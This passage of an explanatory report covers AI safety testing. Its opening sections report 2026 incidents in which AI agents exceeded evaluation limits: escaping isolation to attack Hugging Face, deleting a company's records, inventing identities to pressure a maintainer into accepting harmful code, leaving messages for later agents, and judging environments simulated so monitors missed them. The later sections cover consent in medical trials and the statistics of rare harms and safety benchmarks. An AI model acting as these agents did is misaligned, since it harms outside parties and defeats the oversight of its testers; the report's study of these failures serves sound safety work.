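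AISI's investigation found that no real-world harm resulted, although some actions had limited effects. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting harmful code, but the maintainer refused. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the attempts came close to succeeding and the outcome depended on people being vigilant. The maintainers therefore bore a real risk and did unpaid work to contain it.

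AISI's 8.2% rate doesn't apply to models in general. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. That implies 9 of 43 runs were affected for Mythos 5 (21%), 1 of 35 for Sol (3%), and none of 44 for the other five models. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used what it had left.

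Anthropic's three July incidents involved 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate is far lower than AISI's, but the runs did more damage. AISI counted attempts in one difficult exercise with open internet access, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins across a large and varied set of runs. Neither rate alone measures how much harm the testing caused.

An earlier incident prompted Anthropic's review. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment during testing and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over its testing. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

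California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). These are self-reported cases rather than confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

Such incidents are not inevitable. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. But a first scan can miss cases, as Anthropic's did. Anthropic later extended its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity.

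### What the testers changed

AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its security alert. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted. It has since begun building finer controls on network access, and its testers must now justify connecting an evaluation to the internet. It is also adding monitors that can block an action during a test.

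Anthropic paused its outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its internal ones. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the conditions under which outside testers have resumed. By default, a test must run in an isolated environment without internet access, and the tester should verify the isolation before every evaluation. The instructions must state which targets and actions are allowed. They should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that it has no access, because the latter may turn out to be false. A live monitor should flag any breach to a person and end the exercise.

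Both organisations now also check that the task has a permitted solution. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by exceeding the task's intended limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to do this, but that can't be the whole explanation, because some agents exceeded the limits even when they had the information they needed.

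Anthropic also changed its account of the causes. In July, it described its incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

OpenAI has given outside evaluators more access to its work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, while Apollo Research will assess whether existing safeguards would detect a model secretly working against its developers. These reviews may uncover weaknesses in how OpenAI controls its models, but they don't undo losses outsiders have already suffered.

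Some of the precautions that protect outsiders may make tests less informative. A test isolated from the internet is less realistic, and a model may behave differently in it, so testers could miss some faults. They can at least choose whether to accept that loss. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

### Whether discoveries can make up for harm to outsiders

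When a tool causes an auditor to miss one fault and find another, it is reasonable to compare the two. The auditor chose the tool to find faults, and a better result on one model can make up for a worse result on another, depending on how serious the faults are. The tester also accepts wasted computing in return for information. A loss to a company that had no part in the test is harder to justify.

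The objection starts from the idea that a gain can make up for a loss when the same person experiences both, or when the person who loses agreed to the risk. The company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted met neither condition. Its loss helped Anthropic learn about its models, which mainly benefits Anthropic and future users. Adding up the gains and losses treats the company as though it had been compensated, when the benefit went to others. John Rawls similarly objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism ignores the distinction between persons.

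In the running example, suppose each targeted test had a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming an outside company. Over 100 models, the auditor could expect to cause 0.1 such incidents and detect 1.5 more faults than with the standard test. If all harms are added together, the test is worthwhile as long as an incident is less bad than 15 undetected faults. The objector holds that no number of detected faults would make it acceptable to impose the incident on the company.

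The main reply is that leaving a model untested also exposes people to harm without their consent. AISI argues that its purpose is to find dangerous behaviour so that people can address it before more capable models are widely used. Anthropic says it needs hacking evaluations to design suitable safeguards. If a developer skipped these evaluations and released a model that then attacked companies, those companies would not have agreed to the risk either. Refusing to test would harm different people, and might harm more of them.

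The objector can answer that harming someone is worse than failing to prevent harm. This supports the objection somewhat when AISI runs the test, because AISI doesn't release the models. It supports the objection less when a developer runs the test, because the developer would be responsible for harm from either the test or the release. Requiring testers to eliminate all risk would also rule out almost every test of a capable agent. A more workable rule would forbid testers to impose more than a small risk on outsiders, however much they expect to learn.

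California's public-nuisance claim is more limited than the objection. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe testing could do more harm to companies, public bodies and people online than it is worth to society. Because that argument weighs harms against benefits, a sufficiently valuable test could be acceptable under it.

In the 2026 cases, the reply justifies testing but not the way these tests were run, because the testers could have run a safer evaluation. A discovery can help justify a harm only if there was no safer way to make it, but Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation and saw severely harmful actions in most runs.

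Anthropic's earlier audits, however, had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and the company built the simulation only after it had learned from the real incident what to look for. In the simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how far the results apply to the real world. The incidents revealed something that safer tests had missed, but nobody had planned to expose outside companies to learn it, and nobody can promise a similar discovery in advance to justify exposing another company.

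Compensation answers part of the objection because it goes to the person who lost. A tester can pay for repairs and for the time a maintainer spent dealing with an attack, but payment can't make private data private again. Even full repayment doesn't mean the tester had permission to impose the risk.

### Consent and stopping rules in medical trials

Medical research has separate requirements for consent and for the balance of risk and benefit. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges issued in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, requires the voluntary consent of each human subject. It also requires that the risk not exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. An important discovery therefore can't make up for missing consent.

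An AI tester can't easily ask for consent, because nobody knows beforehand which company an agent might reach. Emergency medicine has a similar problem with unconscious patients, and since 1996 American regulations have allowed some emergency trials without consent. The patient's condition must be life-threatening, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and taking part must offer a possible direct benefit to the patient. The researchers must also consult the community and disclose the trial publicly before it begins. The companies in Anthropic's incidents stood to gain little from the tests beyond learning that their defences were weak, so this exception offers little support for exposing them.

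Trials that deliberately infect volunteers are a closer parallel. *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults* (Killingley, Mann and colleagues, 2022) describes giving the coronavirus to young volunteers in London. The volunteers had consented, but their families and neighbours had not, so the researchers protected these outsiders by keeping the volunteers in quarantine for at least 14 days. Isolating the agent in a hacking evaluation can protect outsiders in the same way, provided that the isolation doesn't depend on the agent's good behaviour.

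Medical trials also plan for the possibility that a treatment does harm. An independent committee reviews the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping early. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave heart-attack survivors either a placebo or a drug that suppresses irregular heartbeats. Doctors were already prescribing such drugs in the hope of preventing sudden death. The trial stopped using two of them in 1989 because too many patients taking them were dying. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports 63 deaths among 755 patients on those two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

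That trial supports the argument that avoiding tests can be dangerous, because without it doctors would probably have kept prescribing the drugs to many more people. But its participants had consented, and stopping the trial early limited how many of them the drugs could harm. The outsiders in the 2026 evaluations had neither protection.

A medical committee usually needs many cases before it acts, because some patients would have died without the drug. An AI tester can often act after a single case, because the records show which agent took an unsanctioned action. AISI's agents took 19 out-of-bounds actions between 25 and 28 July, and a live monitor that ended the evaluation at the first one could have prevented most of them.

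That depends on the monitor detecting the action. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. Separate monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

A trouble-free pilot offers little reassurance either. If 1 run in 23,500 leads to a break-in, as in the set that Anthropic first reviewed, a pilot of 1,000 runs has about a 96% chance of having no break-ins. The first warning could then be a real break-in, unless a monitor blocks the action before it takes effect or the environment has no route to the outside.

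## Means, medians and tails when a few cases carry the result

A short study can easily miss rare gains, just as it can miss rare break-ins. In the running example, all the benefit comes from 5 models in 100. An auditor's conclusion therefore depends on how they summarise the effects and whether their sample includes any of the five.

### What different summaries show

| Summary of the 100 effects | Value | What a reader can't learn from it |
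|---|---|---|
| Mean | +1.5 points | Whether any model loses |
| Median | 0 | Whether there are any large gains or losses |
| Mean after discarding 5% at each end | −2.2 points | That the large gains exist |
| Shares helped and made worse | 5% and 25% | How large the gains and losses are |
| Average of the worst-affected quarter | −10 points | What happens to the other 75 models |
| Average of the best twentieth | +80 points | What happens to the other 95 models |

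The mean is the right summary for someone who wants to find as many faults as possible and considers every fault equally important. But the mean would be the same if every model had gained 1.5 points, so a reader who sees only the mean can't tell that a quarter of the models lost points.

The median (the middle value when the effects are in order) would still be zero if the five 80-point gains were 80-point losses.

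A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the values at each end before averaging. Discarding 5% at each end removes all five large gains but only five of the 25 losses. The remaining 90 effects add up to −200 points, an average of −2.2, so the test appears harmful. Discarding 25% at each end removes every gain and every loss, and the average becomes zero. Statisticians trim data to protect an average against errors such as a misplaced decimal point, but the extreme values in this example are real, and they are the reason for running the test.

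### The average over the worst-affected cases

The average effect on the worst-affected quarter is an example of conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, applies it to the effects of a policy or product change on individual people. For a share α of the cases, the definition is:

CVaR(α) = max over β of { β + E[min(effect − β, 0)] / α }

E is the average over all cases, and β is a cut-off. The maximum occurs when β separates the worst-affected share from the rest. For the worst half of the running example, the cut-off is zero. Losses average 2.5 points per model across the whole collection, and dividing by one half gives an average effect of −5 points for the worst half. Counting gives the same answer, because the worst half contains 25 models that lose 10 points and 25 that don't change. The average effect is −10 points for the worst quarter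 or any smaller share, and it equals the overall mean when the share is the whole collection.

Kallus studied a hypothetical change to French job-search counselling and found that a small average benefit came with harm to a substantial part of the population. He warns against comparing the lowest results under one condition with the lowest under the other. In the running example, the quarter of models that the change affects worst loses 10 points of detection chance. Yet the lowest quarter of detection chances averages 6 points higher with the targeted test (40%) than with the standard one (34%), because that quarter contains different models under each test.

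Measurement error can also make a test look harmful in some cases when it isn't. Suppose an auditor runs each test 16 times on each of 100 models, and the true chance of detection is 40% with either test. Each model's measured effect has a standard error of about 17 points, so the quarter of models with the worst results would average about −22 points even though no model is worse off. The auditor can correct for this by using half of the runs to pick out the worst quarter and the other half to measure its average. The corrected figure will tend to understate the true loss, because the auditor can't pick out exactly the right models from noisy data.

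According to *What's the Harm?* (2022), when each case has only two possible results, such as found or missed, the average effect and the share of cases made worse completely determine the conditional value at risk.

### How much depends on one or two models

The 100 effects add up to +150 points, a mean of +1.5. Removing one of the five large gains leaves 99 effects that add up to +70, and the mean falls to +0.7. Removing two leaves 98 that add up to −10, and the mean falls to −0.1. Removing one of the losses instead would raise the mean only to +1.6.

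Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed a general version of this check. They estimate how much each observation contributes to a result, remove the most influential ones and run the analysis again. In a Mexican trial of small loans to about 16,500 households, removing a single household changed the estimated average effect on profit from −4.5 to +0.4. The original estimate had a standard error of 5.9, so its sign was already uncertain. An Oregon study of public health insurance found benefits on every health measure, most with strong statistical evidence, yet removing about 0.5% of the respondents reversed the sign of most of the estimated effects.

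A larger sample doesn't remove this sensitivity. If an auditor tested 10,000 models with the same mixture of effects, the mean would be about eight standard errors above zero, but removing the right 188 models (1.9%) would still make it negative. Trimming doesn't necessarily help either. Researchers studying cash transfers had already removed the households with the highest consumption, but Broderick and colleagues could still change whether some results were statistically significant by dropping three households.

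Rejecting the targeted test on these grounds would be a mistake, because there is no reason to ignore the models on which it works best. Broderick and colleagues recommend more caution when applying fragile results to somewhat different populations, rather than discarding the results. In the running example, that means asking how common the rare faults will be in the next set of models. The test breaks even when about 3.1% of models have such a fault, because 3.1% of 80 points is about the same as 25% of 10 points. Five cases in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true share from about 2% to 11%, so a developer couldn't be sure that its own models were above the break-even share.

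Finding the influential cases also shows an auditor which ones to inspect. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Dropping 0.003% of the votes changed the top-ranked model. They recalculated the ranking without the selected votes, so every reported reversal is real, though the search may miss some fragile rankings. For a safety test, an auditor could read the transcripts from the two models whose results determine the sign of the average, to see whether the detections were genuine or lucky guesses.

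### How many models a study needs

If 5% of models show a large gain, the chance that a sample of n models contains none of them is 0.95ⁿ. For 10 models, this is about 60%. To have at least a 95% chance of including one, an auditor needs 59 models, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05.

A study of 10 models will almost never produce an estimate close to the true average of +1.5 points. Its average will be about −2.6 if it contains no large gain and about +5.6 if it contains exactly one. The auditor will probably conclude either that the test does harm or that it is several times better than it is.

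Detecting the average effect takes far more models than seeing one large gain. The calculation starts with the standard deviation of the effects:

- The squared effects add up to 5 × 80² + 25 × 10² = 34,500, or 345 per model.
- Subtracting the square of the mean, 2.25, leaves a variance of 342.75.
- The square root is a standard deviation of 18.5 points.

Suppose the auditor wants an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant effect and accepts a 5% risk of finding one where none exists. The usual formula adds 1.96 for the 5% risk to 0.84 for the 80% chance:

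n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 18.5 / 1.5)² ≈ 1,200 models

Even this number assumes that the auditor knows each model's chance of detection exactly. With 16 runs of each test on every model, random variation between runs raises the number of models needed to about 2,200. With one run of each, it is about 17,500. AuditBench has 56 models, which is far too few to detect an average effect of this size but enough to detect larger ones, such as the 22-point gain from scaffolded text completion.

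An auditor may be able to use a limited sample better by first sorting the models into groups. Dang, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *Target-Weighted Neyman Allocation*, recommend giving more of the sample to groups that are common in actual use and to groups whose results vary more. In their example, a group that makes up 20% of the population gets two-thirds of the sample because its results vary four times as much. But the auditor has to estimate the variation from a small pilot study, and a pilot that happens to contain no large gain will make a group look less variable than it is. Dang and colleagues offer a version for small pilots that pulls extreme results towards the middle. This protects against flukes but could also weaken the evidence that a group contains rare large gains.

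### Why the usual confidence intervals mislead

The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the mean. A sample of 30 models has a 21% chance of containing no large gain. Suppose 8 models in such a sample lose 10 points and the rest don't change. The mean is −2.7, and the interval runs from −4.3 to −1.0. The auditor would report with apparent confidence that the targeted test does harm, although its true average effect is +1.5. Every sample of 30 without a large gain gives an interval that excludes the true average, so the 95% interval contains it at most 79% of the time.

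Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, explains why this happens. When a sample contains too few values from a long tail, its mean is too low and its standard deviation is too small, so the interval is centred too low and is too narrow. For a moderately skewed population (the exponential distribution), he calculates that the usual interval needs at least 5,000 observations to be reasonably accurate on each side. The required number rises roughly with the square of the skewness, and the effects in the running example are nearly twice as skewed, so they would need about three and a half times as many observations.

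Bootstrapping is a common alternative. The auditor draws many new samples from the observed effects, with replacement, and measures how much the mean varies between them. But if the original 30 models include no large gain, none of the new samples can include one, so the upper end of the interval can't rise above zero.

When the sample contains some large gains, Hesterberg describes two ways to get a better interval: a version of the bootstrap that allows for skewness, and a formula that adjusts the usual interval directly. For the 100 effects in the running example, the usual interval runs from −2.2 to +5.2 and the adjusted one from −1.2 to +6.2. The adjusted interval extends further towards the large gains because the sample may have contained fewer of them than average. In the sample of 30 without a large gain, the same adjustment moves the interval slightly further from the true mean,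 because the formula can only use the skewness in the sample and the only unusual values there are losses.

A trimmed mean usually has a narrower interval than the ordinary mean, but it estimates a different quantity. With enough models, an auditor could estimate the 5% trimmed mean very precisely at −2.2 and still not know whether the test finds more faults.

To account for large gains that aren't in the sample, the auditor has to make an assumption about them. If none of 30 models has a large gain, the true share of models with one could still be as high as 9.5% (the one-sided 95% upper limit). If each such gain is worth 80 points, the average effect could be as high as about +5. This result is much less decisive than "between −4.3 and −1.0", but it reflects the limits of a 30-model sample.

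Having few runs also makes the estimate for each model less reliable. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations where they knew the true success rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained that rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. If an auditor detects a fault in 16 out of 16 runs, the usual interval has zero width, which implies that the test can never fail. For the same result, the Wilson interval, one of the methods the paper recommends, runs from 81% to 100%.

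### Severity weights and the break-even figure

So far, every point of detection has counted equally. To account for severity, the auditor multiplies each effect by a weight for how much that fault matters relative to the others. The running example has 400 points of gains and 250 points of losses, so the net result is positive as long as a point lost counts less than 1.6 times as much as a point gained (400 divided by 250). This means the five rare faults must be more than 62.5% as serious as the faults in the 25 models that lose.

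The break-even weight is useful because people can often agree that one fault is much worse than another without agreeing on exact weights. If the five rare faults could lead to serious injury and the other 25 are minor annoyances, the test easily passes. But the break-even weight is as uncertain as the effects used to calculate it. If the true share of large gains could be between 2% and 11%, the break-even weight could be between about 0.7 and 3.6. Whether to fix a weight in advance is a question for the acceptance rule.

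Most published benchmarks give little help in choosing weights. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels. The reviewers also argue that scores are not proportional to harm, so halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm to its users.

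Numbering severity levels 1, 2 and 3 assumes that the steps between them are equal. For their trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues asked experts to weight the four levels of a clinical scale. The experts chose 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so a case at the top level counts ten times as much as one at the second-lowest.

The choice of weights can reverse the result of the running example. Suppose the five rare faults are at level 2 and the other 25 are at level 3, the most serious level. If the auditor uses the level numbers as weights, the gains total 800 and the losses 750, so the test has a net benefit. With the experts' weights, the gains total 160 and the losses 250, so the test has a net loss.

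Harm also depends on how many people encounter a fault. In suicide-attempt scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as great, largely because they assumed many more teenagers use ChatGPT. They present the estimate as an illustration, since it combines several rough assumptions and doesn't count actual injuries. Still, it shows why an auditor might give more weight to a fault in a widely used model.

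### Errors from the wording of the judge's instructions

Many safety scores come from a language model judge that labels each response harmful or harmless. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang (2026) tested how much the score depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. Zhang collected responses from six models to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same responses under 12 sets of instructions, with three wordings for each of four styles. All 12 used the same definition of harm.

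The harmful-response rate for one model, DeepSeek V3, varied by 24.2 points, from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the instructions within a single style accounted for differences of up to 20.1 points. The effect was much smaller for some models, and only 2.1 points for GPT-4.1. The rate for copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the benchmark, varied by 39.6 points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4 points.

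A gain of one or two points is therefore not evidence of improvement if the judge's instructions changed between the two measurements. Using the same instructions for both removes much of the error, but some can remain. Sonnet 4.6 was both the judge and one of the six models. Its harmful-response rate averaged 1.9 points lower than that of another model, GLM-5, across the 12 wordings, but it was 7.2 points lower with one wording and 1.8 points higher with another.

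A model's responses before and after a safety intervention would probably be more alike than Sonnet's and GLM-5's are, so more of the error should cancel. It may also be easier to judge whether an auditor has named the right hidden fault than whether a paraphrase infringes copyright. Zhang didn't compare the judgments with human ones, so her results don't show which wording is most accurate. They also come from one benchmark, with one response to each request.

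Testing more models wouldn't remove bias caused by the judge's instructions. A study of 1,200 models could detect an average gain of 1.5 points, but if the instructions favour one of the two tests, the same bias would affect all 1,200. The auditor can check for this by rescoring the saved transcripts with several reasonable wordings of the instructions, chosen before seeing any results. If the gain changes sign from one wording to another, as the difference between GLM-5 and Sonnet did, the study hasn't established which test is better.

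## How many cases are made worse

The running example specifies every model's chances, so the reader knows that 25 models lose. With real data, an auditor has to work out how many cases lost, which is harder than estimating the average effect.

Statisticians define the quantity with potential outcomes, the two results that one case would have under the two conditions. Let Y(0) be a case's result with the standard test or the unchanged system, and Y(1) its result with the targeted test or the intervention. A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. A case is worse off if it would have succeeded under the first condition but fails under the second:

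share made worse = P(Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0)

The share helped is P(Y(0) = 0 and Y(1) = 1), the reverse of the share made worse. The average effect equals the share helped minus the share made worse, so an average of zero means only that the two shares are equal. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus describes a population in which all four combinations of Y(0) and Y(1) are equally common, so the average effect is zero even though a quarter of the people are made worse off.

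A treatment with a large positive average effect can still harm some people. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, imagine a drug that saves 80% of one group of patients and kills the other 20%. In a second group, it saves 60% and makes no difference to the rest. The average effect is 60 percentage points in both groups, but a doctor has reason to hesitate only with the first.

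### What a randomised experiment leaves open

A randomised experiment assigns each case to one condition by chance, so researchers learn the success rate under each condition but never see both results for the same case. Kallus proves that such data can't determine the share of cases made worse, however large the experiment, unless the facts known about each case perfectly predict its result under at least one condition.

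The data do set limits. For cases with the same known characteristics x, let μ₀(x) be the success rate under the old condition and μ₁(x) the success rate under the new one. Then:

max{μ₀(x) − μ₁(x), 0} ≤ share made worse ≤ min{μ₀(x), 1 − μ₁(x)}

The lower limit is the fall in the success rate, or zero if the rate didn't fall. The upper limit is the smaller of the old success rate and the new failure rate, because a case that loses must succeed under the old condition and fail under the new one. Averaging each limit over all the characteristics gives the range for the whole population. Kallus calls these limits sharp, meaning that no narrower range is possible without more information or assumptions.

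Suppose an intervention raises the success rate from 50% to 55% and nothing else is known about the cases. The share of cases made worse could be anywhere from zero to 45%. A case made worse is one that would succeed without the intervention but fails with it, and only 45% of cases fail with it.

| Result for a case | Fewest possible losses | Unrelated results | Most possible losses |
|---|---|---|---|
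| Succeeds under both conditions | 50% | 27.5% | 5% |
| Helped | 5% | 27.5% | 50% |
| Made worse | 0% | 22.5% | 45% |
| Fails under both conditions | 45% | 22.5% | 0% |

All three columns produce the same experimental data. A larger experiment would measure the 50% and the 55% more precisely, but the share of cases made worse could still be anything from 0% to 45%.

Wu and colleagues discuss Xigris, a real drug with a similar problem. In a trial of 1,690 patients with severe sepsis, 25% of those given Xigris died within 28 days, compared with 31% of the control group. American regulators approved it in 2001, although another analysis found that serious bleeding was 1.5 percentage points more common among patients who took it. The manufacturer withdrew it in 2011. By Kallus's formula, the trial's survival rates are consistent with anywhere from none to 25% of the patients dying because of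 the drug. The upper figure is very unlikely, but the survival rates alone can't exclude it.

### Narrowing the range

Facts known about each case before the experiment, which statisticians call covariates, can narrow the range considerably. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard. Success rises from 90% to 98% on the easy cases and from 10% to 12% on the hard ones, so the overall rate still goes from 50% to 55%. At most 2% of the easy cases can have been made worse, because only 2% fail under the new condition. At most 10% of the hard cases can have been made worse, because only 10% succeeded before. The range for all cases shrinks to between 0% and 6%.

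The auditor has to calculate the limits within each group and then average them. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) proves that this order never gives a wider range than the reverse. Here, averaging the success rates first would discard the information about difficulty and bring back the range of 0% to 45%.

Covariates can also raise the lower limit on the share of cases made worse. Suppose success falls from 70% to 60% in one half of the cases and rises from 30% to 50% in the other. The overall rates are again 50% and 55%, but at least 10% of the first half must have been made worse. That is 5% of all cases, so the overall share made worse is between 5% and 35%.

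*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) proves that four groups are enough for an auditor to get the narrowest range. Each case has a chance of success and a chance of failure under each condition, and the auditor sorts cases by which of these four chances is largest. Within each group, the same parts of Kallus's formula apply to every case, so the group's average success rates give the correct limits. The auditor has to estimate the chances, but sorting some cases wrongly only makes the range wider than necessary.

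Even with covariates, the lower limit is zero whenever every group gains on average. As Wu and colleagues point out, people mostly adopt treatments in exactly that situation. They narrow the range with an assumption about the correlation ρ between a case's two results:

share made worse = μ₀(1 − μ₁) − ρ√(μ₀(1 − μ₀)μ₁(1 − μ₁))

When success rises from 50% to 55%, the share of cases made worse is about 22.5% minus 24.9% times ρ. If cases that succeed under one condition tend to succeed under the other, ρ is positive and the share is below 22.5%. If an expert is confident that ρ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the share is between about 5% and 15%. It reaches zero only when ρ is about 0.90, the highest value these success rates allow.

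Wu and colleagues consider it a mild assumption in medicine that a patient's outcomes with and without treatment are positively correlated, because the patient's general health affects both. The assumption is also reasonable for many interventions on AI systems, since a prompt that is hard without the intervention is usually hard with it. But it could easily be wrong for a targeted test, which is designed to find faults the standard test misses. In the running example, the five rare faults are enough to make the correlation between the two tests' chances of detection negative (−0.33).

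A cancer drug can affect a patient directly or through its side effects, and Yan and colleagues define the share of patients made worse by each path. In their example, the direct effect harms half of a population, but the side effects make up for it. In the other half, the direct effect helps and the side effects cancel the benefit. Each path harms half of the people, yet nobody is worse off overall.

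In an audit, the direct path could be the information a tool provides, and the indirect path could be the questions the auditor stops asking to use it. If most of the harm came from the missing questions, the auditor could keep the tool and set a minimum number of questions. Yan and colleagues can only calculate ranges for these shares too, and they have to assume that nothing unmeasured affects both the intermediate step and the result. An auditor could avoid part of that assumption by setting the number of questions experimentally.

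### Running the same case under both conditions

An auditor can often load the same copy of a language model and send it the same prompt under each condition, whereas a doctor can't undo a patient's treatment and then try the alternative. The auditor therefore sees both results and no longer has to rely on Kallus's range.

Replaying works when the case is a prompt or an audited model, but not when it is a person, because someone who has already acted on bad advice can't go back and receive better advice. Replaying a recorded conversation is only a partial substitute, since the user wrote the later messages in response to the original answers.

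Chance adds a new difficulty because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even if nothing has changed. Suppose a model succeeds on a prompt 50% of the time under both conditions. If we run it once under each, there is a 25% chance (50% × 50%) that it succeeds under the first and fails under the second, which looks like a loss. In Kallus's example, a quarter of the people really do lose. With only one run per condition, we can't distinguish a change that harms a quarter of the prompts from one that harms none.

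In the running example, if each test were run once on all 100 models, the standard test would find the fault and the targeted test would miss it in about 24 of them. On average, only 7.5 of those 24 would be among the 25 models for which the targeted test is less likely to detect the fault, so the closeness of 24 to 25 is a coincidence. Nearly all the others would come from the 70 models on which the tests are equally good.

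Counting every fall in a case's success rate as a loss is more misleading with 16 runs per condition than with one, because ties are rarer. With 16 runs, as in AuditBench, and an unchanged success rate of 50%, the measured difference between conditions still has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, or √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 16). The case has a 43% chance of appearing at least slightly worse under the new condition. As the number of runs grows, the proportion of unchanged cases that appear worse approaches half.

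The auditor could count only large falls. A drop of six or more successes out of 16 occurs by chance in 2.5% of unchanged cases at that rate, but this cut-off would detect only about 8% of the models whose true success rate falls from 60% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size in a single model, the auditor would need about 380 runs of each test.

### Counting flips in both directions

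An auditor who can't run each case hundreds of times can still learn a good deal from all the cases together. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two sources of error. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from the evaluator's particular choice of questions. Repeating the runs reduces only the prediction noise. Using the same questions under both conditions can greatly reduce the data noise, because a difficult question lowers both scores.

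The reduction in standard error depends on how often the results disagree. Suppose two models answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions correctly. If each model's correct answers are scattered at random, the models disagree on about 50 questions, and the standard error of the two-question difference is about 7 questions. If the better model answers correctly the same 50 questions as the other model and two more, they disagree on two questions, and the standard error is about 1.4 questions.

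Each disagreement between two conditions is a flip, from good to bad or from bad to good. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the flips. If a change has no net effect, a flip is equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. With b flips for the worse and c for the better, the exact two-sided p-value is:

p = 2 × Σₖ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), for k from 0 to the smaller of b and c

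The value has a maximum of 1. A small p-value means such an uneven split would rarely occur by chance. The formula assumes one pair of results per case. Repeated runs of one prompt aren't independent cases, so an auditor with several runs per case should first calculate each case's success rate under both conditions and then compare those rates.

*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study a change that operators make for speed rather than safety. Mixture-of-experts models process each token with a few of many small subnetworks, called experts, and the change is to use fewer experts per token. The paper tested nine such models on 472 harmful requests, with and without the change. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text, labelled each response safe or harmful. Each request is one case, and it flips for the worse if the change turns its label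 from safe to harmful.

The models always output the most likely next token, which removes most of the randomness. Some remains because the graphics processor's calculations depend slightly on which requests it processes together. The researchers therefore added a rerun control, in which the unchanged model received the same requests in a different order. The table covers five of the models, running about two-thirds of their usual experts, on requests without any added text to discourage refusal.

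| Model | Flips after the change (worse / better) | Flips in the rerun control (worse / better) | Net change in harmful responses | McNemar p-value for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 14 / 14 | 4 / 5 | 0.0 points | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 21 / 5 | 4 / 8 | +3.4 points | 0.002 |
| Moonlight-16B | 15 / 38 | 6 / 12 | −4.9 points | 0.002 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 15 / 11 | 10 / 3 | +0.8 points | 0.56 |
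| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 24 / 24 | 9 / 12 | 0.0 points | 1.0 |

Qwen1.5-MoE gave 36 harmful responses both before and after the change. By Kallus's formula, those totals alone are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 36 responses having become worse. The paired results show that 14 became worse and 14 became better, which an operator who looked only at the average would have missed.

McNemar's test doesn't detect this either, since it measures only the imbalance between the two directions. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues therefore compared the total number of flips with the number in the rerun control. The change flipped 28 labels and the rerun flipped 9, a difference that would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 comparisons. Of these flips, 14 were for the worse after the change and 4 in the rerun, which suggests that the change itself made about 10 requests worse, or 2% of the total.

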